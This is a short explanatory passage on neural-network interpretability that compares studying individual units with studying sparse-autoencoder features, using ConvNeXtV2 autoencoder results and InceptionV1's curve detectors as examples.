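Units also have a practical advantage, because they are part of the network and do not depend on a researcher's choice of penalty, number of clusters or training images. A researcher who studies an autoencoder's features has to check both that each label fits its feature and that the features represent what the network computes. In ConvNeXtV2-Base, the four autoencoders that Bağcı and colleagues tested reproduced only 74% to 85% of the variation in the layer's activity, although classification accuracy hardly changed.

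Researchers understand some units unusually well, above all InceptionV1's curve detectors. Olah and colleagues cite evidence from photographs, synthetic curves and a hand-built circuit. They also found that when they rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead. Later units that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes, which is evidence of what the network uses the detectors for.

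For these curve detectors, the choice between units and directions makes little difference, because Gorton's autoencoder found features that closely match them. The choice matters more for curves at orientations that have no unit of their own, and for mixed units such as 4e:55, whose output alone does not show whether the image contains a cat or a car.
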